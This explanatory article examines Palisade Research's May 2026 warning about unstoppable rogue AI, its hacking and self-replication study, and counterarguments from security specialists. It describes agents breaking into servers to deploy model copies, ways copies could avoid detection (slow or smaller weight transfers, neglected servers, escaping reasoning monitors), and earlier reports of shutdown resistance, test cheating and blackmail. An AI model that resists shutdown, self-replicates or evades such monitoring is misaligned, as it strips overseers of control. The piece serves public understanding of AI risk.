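# Palisade Research's May 2026 warning that a rogue AI could soon be impossible to shut down

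## What the warning said and the terms it uses

In May 2026 Jeffrey Ladish, director of the American nonprofit Palisade Research, warned that people might soon be unable to shut down an artificial intelligence (AI) system that had escaped its operators' control. He gave the warning to The Guardian, which published it on 7 May, the day Palisade released a study in which AI systems broke into test computers and set up working copies of a model there. Futurism quoted him as saying that the world was "rapidly approaching the point" at which "no one would be able to shut down a rogue AI". He reasoned that such a system could "self-exfiltrate", meaning move the file that makes up the model out of its operator's control, and then "copy itself to thousands of computers around the world".

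Palisade, based in Berkeley, California, studies how well AI systems can hack and how far people can control them. It drew attention in 2025 with experiments on shutdown resistance, in which some models disabled a script meant to switch them off, even after the researchers had told them to allow it. Its staff also brief members of the US Congress. Ladish, a co-author of the May study, helped build the information security programme at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, before he started Palisade.

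He also runs an organisation that exists to raise this kind of alarm. In a December 2025 fundraising appeal, Palisade Research named self-replication as its next major focus. It argued that a model that can spread by itself is "much harder to shut down" and that policymakers find the risk "concrete and legible". The warning's conclusion therefore predates the experiment published with it, and the experiment supports only part of that conclusion.

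### The terms, in one example

Ladish described a simple set-up in *All Compute Is Food*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast that same month. A researcher asks a model to solve some maths problems on a laptop. The model's weights, the numbers that training produced and that determine how it responds to any input, are on the servers of its developer, OpenAI, not on the laptop. The laptop runs a much smaller program, the harness, which sends the model its instructions and carries out the commands that come back. If the model replies with the command "whoami", the harness runs it and returns the name of the user account. A model that acts through tools in this way is an agent.

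This agent is easy to stop. The researcher can close the laptop, and OpenAI can cut off access or turn off the servers. Ladish said he sees no threat of anyone losing control of a system at this level.

The researcher could instead replace the OpenAI model with Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Anyone can download the weights, so the researcher can keep them on the same machine as the harness. The machine needs enough memory on its graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs such models. The largest Qwen model in Palisade's study takes up about 119 gigabytes and ran on two data-centre GPUs; smaller ones ran on a single GPU. An agent set up this way has everything it needs on one computer, and Alibaba cannot shut it down.

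Suppose this agent gets into a second computer, copies the weights and the harness there, and starts the model. This is self-replication. The second copy works without the first and can go on to a third machine, so ending the program on the first computer no longer ends the agent. The shutdown that matters for Ladish's warning is stopping every running copy so that the model does not start again. Min (2026) explained to general readers, in *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines*, that switching off one infected computer would not be enough if working copies already existed elsewhere.

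Self-exfiltration is a further step, needed only when a model's weights are guarded. The OpenAI model in the first version of the example cannot copy itself from the laptop, because its weights are not stored there. It would first have to reach the servers that hold them and get the file out. Qwen does not need to do this because its weights are public. In some of Palisade's runs, the agent downloaded Qwen from Hugging Face, a public website for AI models, instead of copying the file from the machine it was working on, though nobody had suggested this.

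### What Palisade tested

In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) instructed agents to break into a named server, take full control of it and set up a working model there. The researchers built each target as a web application with one deliberate security flaw that gave access to a username and password for the whole machine. The agents had to find the flaw themselves, collect the password, log in, transfer the model's files, install the software to run the model and start it. A run counted as a success if the new copy answered requests. In a separate demonstration, one of the smaller Qwen models copied itself from a rented machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India, exploiting a different flaw each time. The demonstration needed one prompt at the start and took 2 hours and 41 minutes. The researchers stopped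 it after the third new copy.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest success rate, 81%, succeeding in 29 of the 36 runs in which it did not refuse the task. Counting its four refusals as failures lowers the rate to 72%. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and the best of the Qwen models each succeeded in 33% of the runs they did not refuse. The researchers had the Claude and GPT agents install Qwen rather than copy themselves, because the agents had no access to their own weights, which are not public. All of these rates come from a single target, an administration page whose software would generate valid login credentials for any user name, including the administrator's.

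Some news accounts missed this distinction. Futurism wrote that researchers told several models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude, to copy themselves onto another PC, which is true only of Qwen. The difference affects what the 81% can show. When Claude succeeded, the machine it had taken over was running Qwen, which is worse at hacking, so any further spread would have depended on Qwen's skill. Air and colleagues suggest that a capable rogue system might choose to spread this way, by substituting a smaller model for itself, though it is doubtful that this would still be the AI "copying itself".

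### The claim, piece by piece

Ladish claimed that if a rogue AI appeared, meaning one that acts against its operators' wishes and outside their control, people would soon have no way to stop it. He did not claim that one exists or is bound to appear. Someone who thinks current models would not try to escape can therefore accept his claim, although they will worry about it less.

Researchers distinguish between capability, which is what a model can do when told to, and propensity, which is what it tends to do without being told. Air and colleagues measured only capability, and Ladish called the work "a capability test, not a propensity test". The prompts left the agents little room to show their own inclinations. One included a "non-negotiable" instruction not to stop until the new copy was confirmed to be working.

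So the 81% is not evidence that Claude wants to spread. GPT-5.4 refused 46 of its 82 runs, and the largest Qwen model refused 77 of 124. Leaving those runs out is reasonable in a test of ability, because a model that declines has not shown whether it could have succeeded. The refusals are also weak evidence about propensity, because Qwen's were inconsistent and the researchers could get around them by presenting the same job as a hacking competition or a safety test.

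The boldest words in the warning are "no one", which taken literally include the developer, the cloud companies, the police and every government, all working together and willing to make any sacrifice. Ladish was more careful on the podcast. He said people might have to shut down the internet to stop an AI running on a million computers, which he called "not impossible" but "pretty terrifying". The study also uses milder wording, describing a spreading agent as becoming a population of agents that "no one can easily shut down". The word "easily" makes this a different claim that is much easier to defend. The warning more plausibly means that nobody could stop such an AI without sacrifices people would be unwilling to make. That would still count as what the field calls loss of control, which includes cases where people can correct or stop an AI only by making extreme sacrifices.

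In that sentence, Ladish also doesn't say how much damage the AI would do. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) says the consequences of autonomous replication could range from a particularly malignant spam bot to costly cyberattacks. An AI that is impossible to get rid of could still be mostly a nuisance, as some computer viruses are.

The phrase "rapidly approaching" doesn't specify a date. Ladish evidently did not think the point had come. In the podcast, he discussed whether a frontier model could get its own weights out of a developer's servers and said "I don't think we're probably there yet", adding that he did not know. The case for "rapidly" is based largely on the trend in Palisade's own results, where the success rate of Anthropic's models rose from 6% to 81% between releases nine months apart. Without a date, the forecast is hard to prove wrong. Seven months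 without an incident would not disprove it, but evidence can show whether the abilities it depends on are getting closer.

Ladish gave two abilities as the reason a rogue AI could become impossible to shut down: getting its weights out and copying them to thousands of computers. The study did not test the first. The Qwen weights were either already on the machine where each agent started or available to download, and no agent tried to take a file that a company was guarding.

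The first ability matters less if the rogue AI is an open-weight model. Air and colleagues treat this as a separate danger, in which a person deliberately releases a self-copying agent as a new kind of computer worm. Such a worm would not need stolen weights or a goal of escaping, and they consider the required skills already within reach. It would not strictly be rogue at first, since it would be doing what its maker wanted, but it would become so in practice if its maker could no longer recall it.

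The study provides more evidence on the second ability, but its numbers are well short of thousands. Agents copied a model to one machine and, in the chain, to three in succession. Palisade also published a simulator that extrapolates from these results to much larger numbers, assuming that targets never run out. The agents in the experiment did not have to look for targets, because they received the address of a reachable machine with a known type of weakness and the right hardware. Air and colleagues think that finding such machines on the open internet is probably the main obstacle to self-replication outside the laboratory, but they did not test this.

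To get from "thousands of computers" to "no one would be able to shut down", Ladish also assumes, without saying so, that nobody could remove copies from enough places. Earlier research on replication treats avoiding removal as a separate skill. RepliBench, a set of tests from 2025 that Air and colleagues describe, divides replication into obtaining resources, getting the weights out, deploying them on new computers and persisting there. Palisade's agents did all of the deployment step, and in a sense they obtained resources, by hijacking machines instead of paying for them. They never had to persist, because the target machines had no web application firewall or intrusion detection, and nobody was trying to find the copies or turn them off.

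## Ladish's argument that shutdown would stop working

Ladish gave much of the reasoning behind his sentence to The Guardian in his interview on The Cognitive Revolution, and Palisade's publications supply most of the rest. In its strongest form, the argument has six steps:

1. An AI system is pursuing a goal. Its operators want it to stop, and it carries on. The warning only implies this, through the word "rogue", but Ladish argued for it in the interview.
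2. The system copies its weights to a computer that its operators do not control. Ladish states this outright.
3. It breaks into other computers powerful enough to run it and starts copies there. Ladish states this too, though the warning leaves out how the system would find them.
4. Each copy makes more copies. The warning leaves this implicit, while Palisade's study spells it out.
5. The copies multiply faster than people remove them, and they are in many countries at once. Palisade makes the point about countries. The comparison of speeds is implicit.
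6. No single switch remains that would stop them all. This is Ladish's conclusion.

An open-weight model can start at the third step. The argument does not require the AI to be hostile to people or more intelligent than they are. Air and colleagues point out that malicious software that copies itself is already routine. An ordinary computer worm has a built-in method of attack, so fixing the flaw it exploits stops it from spreading. An AI agent could look for a new flaw on an unfamiliar machine and change its approach when defenders responded.

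### Why an AI would carry on

Ladish attributes the shutdown resistance that Palisade recorded in 2025 mainly to a drive to finish tasks. He said in the interview that today's models have "not yet developed a survival drive". He also doesn't think they are scheming over the long term. He said a model that can work on its own for only 12 or 24 hours can't really steer events towards a distant outcome.

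Ladish worries about the agents AI companies are trying to build next. An agent able to run a company or a political campaign would have to pursue a goal for months, and shutdown would get in the way of almost any goal. The AI Security Institute's 2025 *RepliBench* announcement made a similar point, citing experiments suggesting that models can recognise independence from human oversight as useful "for a wide range of values". The risk therefore depends largely on whether developers can build agents that pursue long-term goals and still accept correction. This is part of what researchers call alignment, and Ladish doubts that present methods will achieve it.

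One of Ladish's reasons is that developers train models by rewarding good results, which works only as far as they can tell good results from bad ones. Models cheat most, he said, on tasks that are hard to check. He pointed to a report by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models' abilities, and said its staff had spent most of their effort getting models not to cheat. He expects training to fail worst on the most important outcomes, such as a powerful system's effect on people over 20 or 50 years, because these are much harder to check than a piece of code.

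He also gives little weight to what models say about ethics. He said he would think well of a friend who gave moral advice as good as Claude's, but could not trust a friend who lied as often as Claude does. A person who gave such good advice would rarely lie that often. Ladish compared this to his own religious upbringing, in which he learned to look obedient while doing as he liked. He expects models trained only on their behaviour to learn something similar.

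Nathan Labenz, the podcast's host, offered a more hopeful reading, saying that developers seem to cut each known kind of bad behaviour by two-thirds or more in the next generation of models, though never to zero. Ladish called one of the training techniques involved "a patch". He doubted that such fixes would survive more intense training unless researchers understood how training shapes a model's motives. Competition could make matters worse, because agents that negotiate or make money for their owners will often do better by deceiving people. He pointed to orchids that evolved to attract pollinating insects by looking like a mate. Since these plants have no mind, he took this as a sign that deception will arise in AI systems without anyone teaching it.

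This evidence gives reason to expect trouble, but Ladish accepts that a model that cheats on a coding test is still very different from one that leaves a data centre to avoid correction. He compared today's failures to those of a dog that behaves well until its owner leaves the room and then eats the food on the table. He said it would be significant progress if models stopped cheating on tasks that are hard to check. He also praised Anthropic's research into why some models resorted to blackmail in an experiment, because it traced the behaviour to training.

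### Computing power as food

A copy of a model's weights does nothing until a computer runs it, so a rogue AI would need a steady supply of machines. Ladish said "all compute is food", where compute means computing power. An agent with more compute can run more copies of itself or think longer about each decision. It could get more legitimately by earning money for a company that then bought more GPUs. An impatient agent, or one at risk of shutdown, might instead steal software developers' access keys and, in his example, suddenly have 100 times as much.

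Ladish estimated that a few million of the world's billions of computers currently have chips suited to running AI models, and he called finding them "a somewhat difficult problem". He suggested that a rogue AI could reach them through people who already have access. Programmers build their software from shared libraries, and an attacker who corrupts one popular library can reach the computers of everyone who installs the update, as human hackers already do. From a developer's laptop, an agent could move on to the GPUs that the developer uses.

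Ladish expects more of the world's computers to become usable by a rogue AI over time. He compared this to cooking, which let early humans eat things they could not otherwise digest. A large model could train a smaller version of itself to run on a home computer such as a Mac mini. More capable models might split their work across many weak machines, or rewrite the owner's own program to use less computing power and run on the remainder, so that the owner noticed nothing. Ladish said computer scientists already know how to do this kind of thing, but he was describing what future models might manage, and no agent in Palisade's study did any of it.

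An AI could also gain access to systems by manipulating people. In his written introduction to the episode, Labenz attributes to Ladish the view that humans will remain vulnerable to social engineering, meaning deception that gets someone to hand over access, even if defenders have better technology. In the interview, Ladish spoke more broadly about persuasion. He and Labenz discussed an online essay about chatbot users who became attached to an AI persona and posted prompts designed to make other chatbots adopt it. Ladish called this self-replication "at the level of the persona". It is an odd precedent for his warning, because a company could switch off the models those personas ran on, but the personas spread without hacking because users posted the prompts themselves.

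Hijacked computers would still depend on people for electricity and repairs. Ladish thinks an AI could live with this for a long time, much as a virus that can't reproduce on its own uses the machinery of the cell it infects. He said AI systems would have to run their whole supply chain, from mines to chip factories, to control the world, or have enough influence over people to get them to run it. Escaping shutdown requires much less, since the owners of the hijacked machines would keep them running for their own purposes.

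Ladish said that a few thousand copies might be enough to work out a plan for breaking back into an AI company, where much of the world's computing power is. AI companies plan to catch dangerous behaviour largely by reading the reasoning that their models write out as they work, but copies running elsewhere would escape this monitoring. On this account, the copies would be dangerous mainly because nobody could see what they were planning, and this could matter well before there were too many to remove.

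### How quickly the copies could multiply

Palisade's public simulator illustrates the argument by projecting how quickly an AI agent could multiply. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*, the simulator uses the success rates and copying times measured in the study, lets the copies make further copies, and assumes that they never run out of targets. With the results for Claude Opus 4.6, one agent becomes 13,000 in twelve hours in the simulation.

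Growing from one copy to 13,000 in 12 hours takes about 13.7 doublings, or about one every 53 minutes. The demonstration that ran from Canada to India had a similar pace, with three new copies in 161 minutes, or one every 54 minutes. But each copy in that demonstration attacked only one further machine, so the total rose from one to four. If every copy had kept attacking, the total would have reached eight in the same time. The simulated total is possible only if copies keep attacking.

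It also appears to treat every copy as another Opus. In the experiment, Opus installed the largest Qwen model, which succeeded in only 19% of its own attempts, excluding refusals. If all attempts take equally long and 81% succeed, the number of copies grows by a factor of 1.81 each round and reaches about 13,000 after 16 rounds of 45 minutes. If instead one Opus agent keeps attacking at its own rate while the Qwen copies it installs attack at theirs, there would be about 65 copies after the same 16 rounds. Even that assumes Qwen keeps succeeding 19% of the time, but its success rate fell to 9% against the second machine in a chain and 6% against the third, where the flaws were different.

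The assumption of endless targets also fails quickly. At one doubling every 53 minutes, the simulated population would pass three million in about 19 hours, which is in the range of Ladish's estimate of how many suitable computers exist. Palisade presents the figure as an upper limit, not a realistic baseline. The simulator is best read as a demonstration of how steep exponential growth is. It cannot show how fast an AI would spread on the real internet, because it leaves out the time needed to find suitable machines.

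Ladish's argument only requires copying to be faster than removal, so that the average copy makes more than one further copy before someone finds it and turns it off. At the simulator's pace, defenders would have to remove the average copy within about 76 minutes (the doubling time divided by the natural logarithm of 2) to stop the number of copies from growing. If a copy needed a month to find and break into its next machine, defenders would have a month to remove it. Nobody has measured either speed outside a laboratory, so this comparison is the weakest part of the argument as Ladish presents it.

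The argument is stronger on why partial success would not be enough. If defenders removed 99.9% of 13,000 copies, the remaining 13 would become 13,000 again in under nine hours at the same pace. This supports the remark by Air and colleagues that a self-spreading agent "cannot be contained at a single point". On the podcast, Ladish was responding to the comedian Jon Stewart, who had asked how dangerous a thing can be if people can kill it by unplugging its brain. Ladish said that people might not know where the brain was, or that it might be in a million places.

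National borders would hinder people trying to shut down the agent more than the agent itself. According to The Decoder, Palisade found that its agent could move between countries as easily as between machines in the same region, and called shutting down such an agent a jurisdictional nightmare. An American court order does not bind the owner of a server in Finland or India. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* that even within the United States, neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut the power to an escaped AI quickly.

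### The threat models behind the study

Researchers had described much of this danger before Palisade ran its experiment. In 2023, METR staff used the term "autonomous replication and adaptation" for a set of AI abilities. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, summarises these as acquiring computing power, copying weights to new servers, and adapting to challenges such as attempts at shutdown. In 2024, METR set out a threat model (a description of how a particular harm could come about) called rogue replication. According to Air and colleagues, AI agents in this threat model acquire resources and evade shutdown on their own.

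This differs from simple copying because the AI must also adapt. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) divides autonomous replication into getting the weights out and then adapting to the new environment. A copy that starts up on an unfamiliar server and stops working a day later, when the owner changes a setting, has replicated without adapting. In METR's version, the agents also have to keep finding resources, because a population that cannot replace the machines it loses will die out. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the result as a "self-sustaining population" that outlives the task its operator gave it. An organisation might believe it had retired an agent while copies kept running, and could still be held responsible for what they did.

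These sources differ on whether shutdown would become impossible or only very difficult. *The Closing Window* says only that shutting down a catastrophically dangerous system of this kind "could prove extraordinarily difficult". *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* concludes, as Ladish does, that no party could enforce a shutdown once the population was loose. Its reason is that no body has authority over all the systems involved, but governments facing a serious emergency could create one.

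RepliBench turned the threat model into something researchers could test. Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, in *RepliBench*, wrote separate tasks for each of the four abilities that replication requires. Palisade's study exercised some of them much more than others:

| Ability | Examples of RepliBench tasks | What Palisade's agents did |
|---|---|---|
| Obtain resources | Open a cloud-computing account; fool an identity check with a fabricated ID and a matching selfie | Took over machines that the researchers had pointed them to, without paying or passing an identity check |
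| Exfiltrate weights | Copy weights to another server past security measures such as encryption | Copied or downloaded files that nobody was guarding |
| Replicate onto computers | Install a model and its agent program across a network, so that each copy can do the same | Did this in full, over three further machines |
| Persist | Build a system for controlling a network of machines | Did not attempt it |

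RepliBench tested the parts of self-replication separately. The AI Security Institute reasoned that a model that could not do every part probably could not replicate by itself, but it did not claim that a model that could do every part would be able to replicate. Palisade joined several parts into one continuous run, which shows that they can work together, but it made each part fairly easy.

Earlier experiments had combined fewer steps. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025) reported that an older Qwen model copied itself from start to finish in 70% of attempts, but the researchers had given it direct access to the target. Ladish said that giving a model a login key tests whether it can do a system administrator's job. He was more interested in whether it could get into a computer it was not supposed to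 reach.

Hacking also gives models a way around identity checks, which had held them back. The best model in RepliBench's 2025 results, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. But Black and colleagues found that models struggled to pass the identity checks that banks and cloud companies use, and to set up copies that would keep running. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (February 2026) still listed identity checks among the steps that models could not reliably complete. An agent that takes over someone else's server doesn't have to open an account, but it does have to stay hidden from the server's owner, which makes it harder to keep running.

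AI companies have given replication less weight in their safety policies. Anthropic first made it a threshold for stricter safeguards, then downgraded it in 2024 to a "checkpoint" that did not require them, and removed it from that set of thresholds in 2026. According to Air and colleagues, OpenAI moved replication from the risks it tracks to a research category, so it no longer delays a model's release. A high score on a test like Palisade's would not by itself trigger those safeguards at Anthropic or delay a release at OpenAI.

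### When the argument would hold, and what Ladish proposes

Ladish thinks this outcome is avoidable, and in the interview he described two possible futures. If models improve very quickly, they may find uses for computing power that people did not expect for years, and then it is "probably game over pretty fast". If progress is more gradual, agents will be excellent hackers but poor long-term planners. People would still be better at strategy and have capable agents of their own for defence. In that case he expects AI worms to take over some badly protected computers but few well-protected ones, and he thinks people could probably stay in control of their own infrastructure.

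The sentence in The Guardian omits this large qualification. In the gradual scenario, people might never remove every copy from every neglected server, but they would still control the most important systems. The more severe version of the warning depends on models surpassing people at strategy and coordination, which a test of hacking and copying cannot measure.

Ladish wants to prevent the fast future. Recursive self-improvement means using AI systems to build better AI systems, which then build better ones still. If each round came sooner than the last, the result could be what researchers call an intelligence explosion. Ladish said it would be "pretty insane" to hand AI development over to AI entirely while researchers understand so little about what drives the agents. He thought it plausible that researchers would be ready to do so in five or ten years. The Cognitive Revolution put his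 position more firmly in its introduction to the episode, saying that the only strategy he really believes in is an international agreement not to use self-improving AI to set off an intelligence explosion, at least until people know much better how to design and control AI motives.

Ladish mostly described how countries could reach such an agreement. Each company fears that a rival will go ahead if it holds back, so he wants governments to step in. The United States and China would need a way to monitor, without relying on trust, where each other's advanced chips are and roughly what they are being used for. They could then agree to avoid the most dangerous uses while continuing to develop products and medicines. He believes the monitoring is technically feasible and that the politics are harder. Researchers would use the time gained for interpretability, the study of what happens inside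 a model, so that they could check its motives instead of inferring them from its behaviour.

He also said that cloud companies should know who their customers are and watch closely for intruders, and that they have good reason to do so anyway because of human hackers. These measures, along with a record of where the chips are, would help against copies running in large data centres but would do less about a small model on a home computer. An agreement on self-improvement would also not remove the open-weight models that people have already downloaded, including the Qwen models that copied themselves in Palisade's study.

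## The security specialists' argument that the copies would be caught

Ladish's argument depends on copies spreading faster than people remove them. Several specialists who commented on Palisade's study doubted that the copies would get far before someone caught them. They accepted the result but thought it showed less than the warning implied, because self-copying software is an old problem and the test machines were unusually easy to break into. They also thought an AI model was too big to move without being noticed.

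Jamieson O'Reilly, who works in offensive security (testing systems by attacking them), told The Guardian that the study was probably the first to show an AI model exploiting flaws to copy itself to a new server, according to Futurism. He was not very impressed, because malicious software had been "moving copies of itself around for decades". He said the new part was doing it with a language model that runs on the hijacked machine, and he knew of nobody who had done that outside a laboratory.

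Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* quoted experts who took a similar view. Jeff Watkins, chief AI officer at the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence, said Palisade's agent had performed fairly standard intrusion steps. Antoine Casanova-Mazet, head of innovation at HIM Business School, called the agent "a worm with a planner attached", but thought the speed of improvement was new.

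The comparison with worms is only partly reassuring. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues note in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) that in 2017 the WannaCry worm encrypted hundreds of thousands of systems within days and disrupted Britain's National Health Service. The worm spread even though a patch for the flaw it used had been available for months.

### How easy the test machines were

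O'Reilly compared the test environments to "soft jelly". He said the outcome might look far less frightening on a company network with even a medium level of monitoring.

Air and colleagues concede much of this. Besides the missing firewall and intrusion detection, their targets had no rate limiting, which slows repeated attempts, and no software monitoring the machine itself for suspicious activity.

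The stored passwords probably helped the agents even more. Someone who breaks into a real website usually controls only the website and has to find another way into the computer that runs it. Palisade's web applications held a username and password for that computer, which Air and colleagues say real applications rarely do. Claude Opus 4.6 found the password in 35 of the 36 runs it did not refuse, and in all 35 it then logged in and took full control of the machine. Its overall success rate of 81% is therefore a poor guide to how it would do on a network where each of those steps was a separate obstacle.

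Air and colleagues used four types of flaw that turn up regularly in real software, though in simple forms. The Decoder reports that they think hardened defences would stop most attempts immediately, which is in effect what O'Reilly told The Guardian. Both sides therefore expect well-defended networks to hold for now, but they differ on how reassuring that is, given how many computers are not well defended.

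Ladish argued that this protection may weaken. On The Cognitive Revolution, he said that every computer has flaws, but most people have not been hacked because automatic updates fix the known flaws and unknown ones are expensive to find. He suggested that the Chinese government might have to spend $100,000 to hack one person, so it would choose its targets carefully. He expects AI to make such attacks much cheaper, and pointed to Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that is very good at finding unknown flaws. Software companies can use the same models to find and fix flaws first, and he said it was unclear whether attackers or defenders would benefit more.

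Guan and colleagues tested an AI worm on a more varied network than Palisade's. They built 33 virtual machines, including Linux servers, Windows computers and small internet-connected devices, and gave them weaknesses that are common on company networks. In 15 seven-day experiments, the worm spread to an average of 20.4 machines. It also read published security advisories and used them to exploit three flaws that became public only after its model's training had ended. An AI worm could therefore exploit a newly announced flaw before a company installs the patch.

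This weakens the objection that AI agents can break into only the simplest test machines, but it does little to answer the point about monitoring. Guan and colleagues deliberately gave the worm no way to hide its activity. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes the network as deliberately vulnerable and treats the experiment as better evidence that such a worm can adapt than that it can avoid detection. The analyst firm Forrester wrote in *Autonomous Malware Is No Longer Theoretical* that modern security controls could have detected the worm's failed break-in attempts. It added that criminals would not share the researchers' ethical limits and could, for example, encrypt the worm's traffic or suppress the logs that record an intrusion.

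### How conspicuous a model is

O'Reilly argued that a model's size would make copying it easy to notice. He asked people to imagine the noise of sending 100 gigabytes through a company network after every successful hack. For a skilled attacker, he said, it would be like walking through a china shop "swinging around a ball and chain". Watkins agreed that replicating a full model "is not like copying a small worm across a network".

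Slammer, a worm that spread across the internet in 2003, was 376 bytes long and fit into a single network packet. WannaCry was a few megabytes. The largest Qwen model in Palisade's study is 119 GB, more than 300 million times the size of Slammer and tens of thousands of times the size of WannaCry.

The time needed to send a file is its size in bits divided by the speed of the connection. A byte is eight bits, so a 100 GB file is 800 gigabits and takes 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes, to send at 1 gigabit per second. A model's file size depends on how many parameters (the individual numbers in its weights) it has and how precisely each one is stored. Developers often use 16 bits, or two bytes, per parameter, so a model with 27 billion parameters takes up 54 GB. Rounding each parameter to 4 bits reduces that to about 14 GB.

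| File | Size | Time at 1 gigabit per second | Time at 100 megabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Reilly's example | 100 GB | 13 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Largest Qwen model in the study | 119 GB | 16 minutes | 2 hours 39 minutes |
| 27-billion-parameter model, 16 bits | 54 GB | 7 minutes | 1 hour 12 minutes |
| 27-billion-parameter model, 4 bits | about 14 GB | 2 minutes | 18 minutes |

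These are minimum times because they assume the transfer uses the whole connection. A connection running at full capacity for two hours would stand out to anyone watching the traffic on an ordinary office network.

Slow connections would also hold back the spread. In Palisade's experiments, a complete replication took 30 to 60 minutes. At 100 megabits per second, just sending the largest Qwen model would take longer than that, and there would be time for at most four rounds of copying in twelve hours. With a success rate of 81%, one agent would become about 11, compared with the 13,000 in Palisade's simulation. But this limit matters least in data centres, which usually have much faster connections and house many of the computers that can run a large model.

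### How an AI could make less noise

Using a smaller model is the simplest way to reduce the noise. In Palisade's tests, the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model that spread from Canada to India succeeded more often than the 119 GB model. Rounding the smaller model's weights to 4 bits would make it even easier to move, but rounding usually makes a model somewhat less accurate, which could matter in an attack with so many steps. Rounding would shrink the larger model proportionally less, because its file already uses only about one byte for each of its 122 billion parameters.

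An AI could also send the file slowly. Sending 119 GB over ten days would take about 1.1 megabits per second, about 1% of a 100-megabit connection. Traffic at that level would be hard to detect by volume alone, but defenders would have ten days to discover the AI before it finished one copy. The 4-bit version of the smaller model would take a little over a day at the same speed. O'Reilly's objection is therefore strongest against a large AI that copies itself quickly.

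On some machines, a large transfer would not look odd. Air and colleagues point out that people who work with AI routinely move big models and start new copies of them. The agents that downloaded Qwen from Hugging Face got it where a legitimate user would. Unlike a known worm, the model file would not be proof of an intrusion. The agents also transferred the weights by several methods and set up each copy a little differently, so there was no fixed pattern to search for. Other signs remained, including unusual GPU activity and scans of the network for other machines.

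Guan and colleagues' worm avoided most of the large transfers by putting the model only on hijacked machines that had a GPU. Copies on weaker machines sent queries to one of those GPU machines and received instructions back. O'Reilly's assumption of a 100 GB transfer to "every" new host therefore doesn't hold for this design. However, the infected machines exchange messages regularly, which a careful defender might notice.

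Finally, an AI could avoid networks that anyone is watching. Labenz said on the podcast that he was not sure he would notice a rogue program on the Mac mini in his own office. Some company servers get little more attention. The security firm Hunt.io analysed the logs of an attacker who hijacked servers running Redis, a widely used database program, to mine cryptocurrency (*Redis Cryptomining Botnet Compromised 3,562 Servers, Exposed by the Operator's Own Files*). The databases' main weakness was that they did not require a password. Some were running a version from 2015, which suggests that nobody had maintained them for years.

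The same logs also support the specialists. The attacker had a list of 12,966 servers and got into 22% to 26% of its targets in each of the two main runs. A password requirement stopped most of the other attempts. The attacker tried two other techniques a total of 2,810 times, and they failed every time. An AI agent might have done better than this conventional attacker, which had a fixed set of tools, but even basic precautions protected most of the servers.

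Neither Labenz's Mac mini nor a forgotten database server could run a large model well. Renting the two GPUs that the largest Qwen model needs costs $5 to $8 an hour, according to Air and colleagues, and someone paying that much has a reason to notice if the machine is doing work they didn't ask for. The computers where a rogue AI could hide most easily are therefore often the least useful to it. This is a better argument for the specialists than the size of the file.

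### Noticing an intrusion and removing every copy

Futurism took O'Reilly to mean that a large model would almost certainly be caught before it got out of hand, but his quoted remarks are only about how much noise the transfer would make. That noise makes it likely that somebody would notice an intrusion somewhere. Noticing an intrusion doesn't mean that people would then find and remove every copy, and Ladish's warning depends on whether they could.

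Defenders have to detect copies quickly to keep their number from growing. Air and colleagues cite a 2024 report by the security company Mandiant that gave ten days as the median time companies took to detect an intrusion. Human intruders often try to stay quiet, so a noisy AI might be found sooner. But a copy that survived for ten days and attacked one new machine every hour would make 240 attempts. If defences stopped 99% of them, the copy would still produce two or three new ones, and the total would keep growing. Defences would have to stop about 99.6% of attempts to prevent that. If defenders removed each copy within a day, it would make only 24 attempts, and stopping 96% of them would be enough.

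One attempt an hour is probably too high an estimate, since the AI would need to keep finding suitable machines. Guan and colleagues' worm reached a new machine only about once every eight hours, even with all of its copies working on a network full of known weaknesses. At a slower pace, ordinary defences could keep the number of copies down even if they were far from perfect. The specialists have a good case that an AI like those Palisade tested would spread far more slowly than the simulation suggests, and might die out.

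Noticing one copy would also help people deal with the rest, because investigators could publish how it got in and other companies could check their own systems. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* lists several measures that would still block the routes Guan and colleagues' worm used, including cancelling stolen passwords, isolating infected machines and dividing a network into sections that cannot freely reach each other. But these measures protect only the networks whose owners take them. A copy on a neglected server would be unaffected and could attack again when a new flaw became public. Ordinary botnets have survived this way, and some have returned after the police disrupted them.

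Defenders might not have to clean every infected device, however. A copy of Guan and colleagues' worm on a machine without a GPU cannot plan an attack unless it can reach a GPU machine that is running the model. If defenders removed the worm from all of those GPU machines, the remaining copies could not plan attacks. This would be much less work than cleaning the whole network, but defenders would have to clean every machine running the model, because the worm's designers spread the model across several machines so that losing any one of them would not stop the worm.

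## The argument that control would be lost in other ways first

Ladish and the security specialists disagree about how far a model could spread across the internet before people stopped it. Other experts doubt that escape onto the internet is the main danger. Some expect criminals to do serious harm with AI agents well before any agent acts on its own. Others think an AI acting on its own would have little reason to leave its developer's systems, where it already has better computers and more access than it could find elsewhere.

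### Criminals with agents

The experts who spoke to Live Science were more worried about people than about runaway AI. Watkins said the realistic near-term concern was "threat actors using agentic AI to accelerate familiar attack chains", meaning that criminals would use agents to speed up the kinds of break-ins they already carry out. He thought self-replication was "probably less urgent" for now than ransomware, stolen passwords and other routine threats, though he saw Palisade's result as a warning of where those threats are heading.

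A criminal doesn't need an agent that can copy itself. The agent can attack other machines while running on the criminal's own computer, or on a commercial model through an ordinary account, so it doesn't have to move a 100 GB file or find a victim with the right GPU. In six of Palisade's runs, Claude Opus 4.6 failed to get a copy working on the target but still took full control of it, which would have been enough for a thief.

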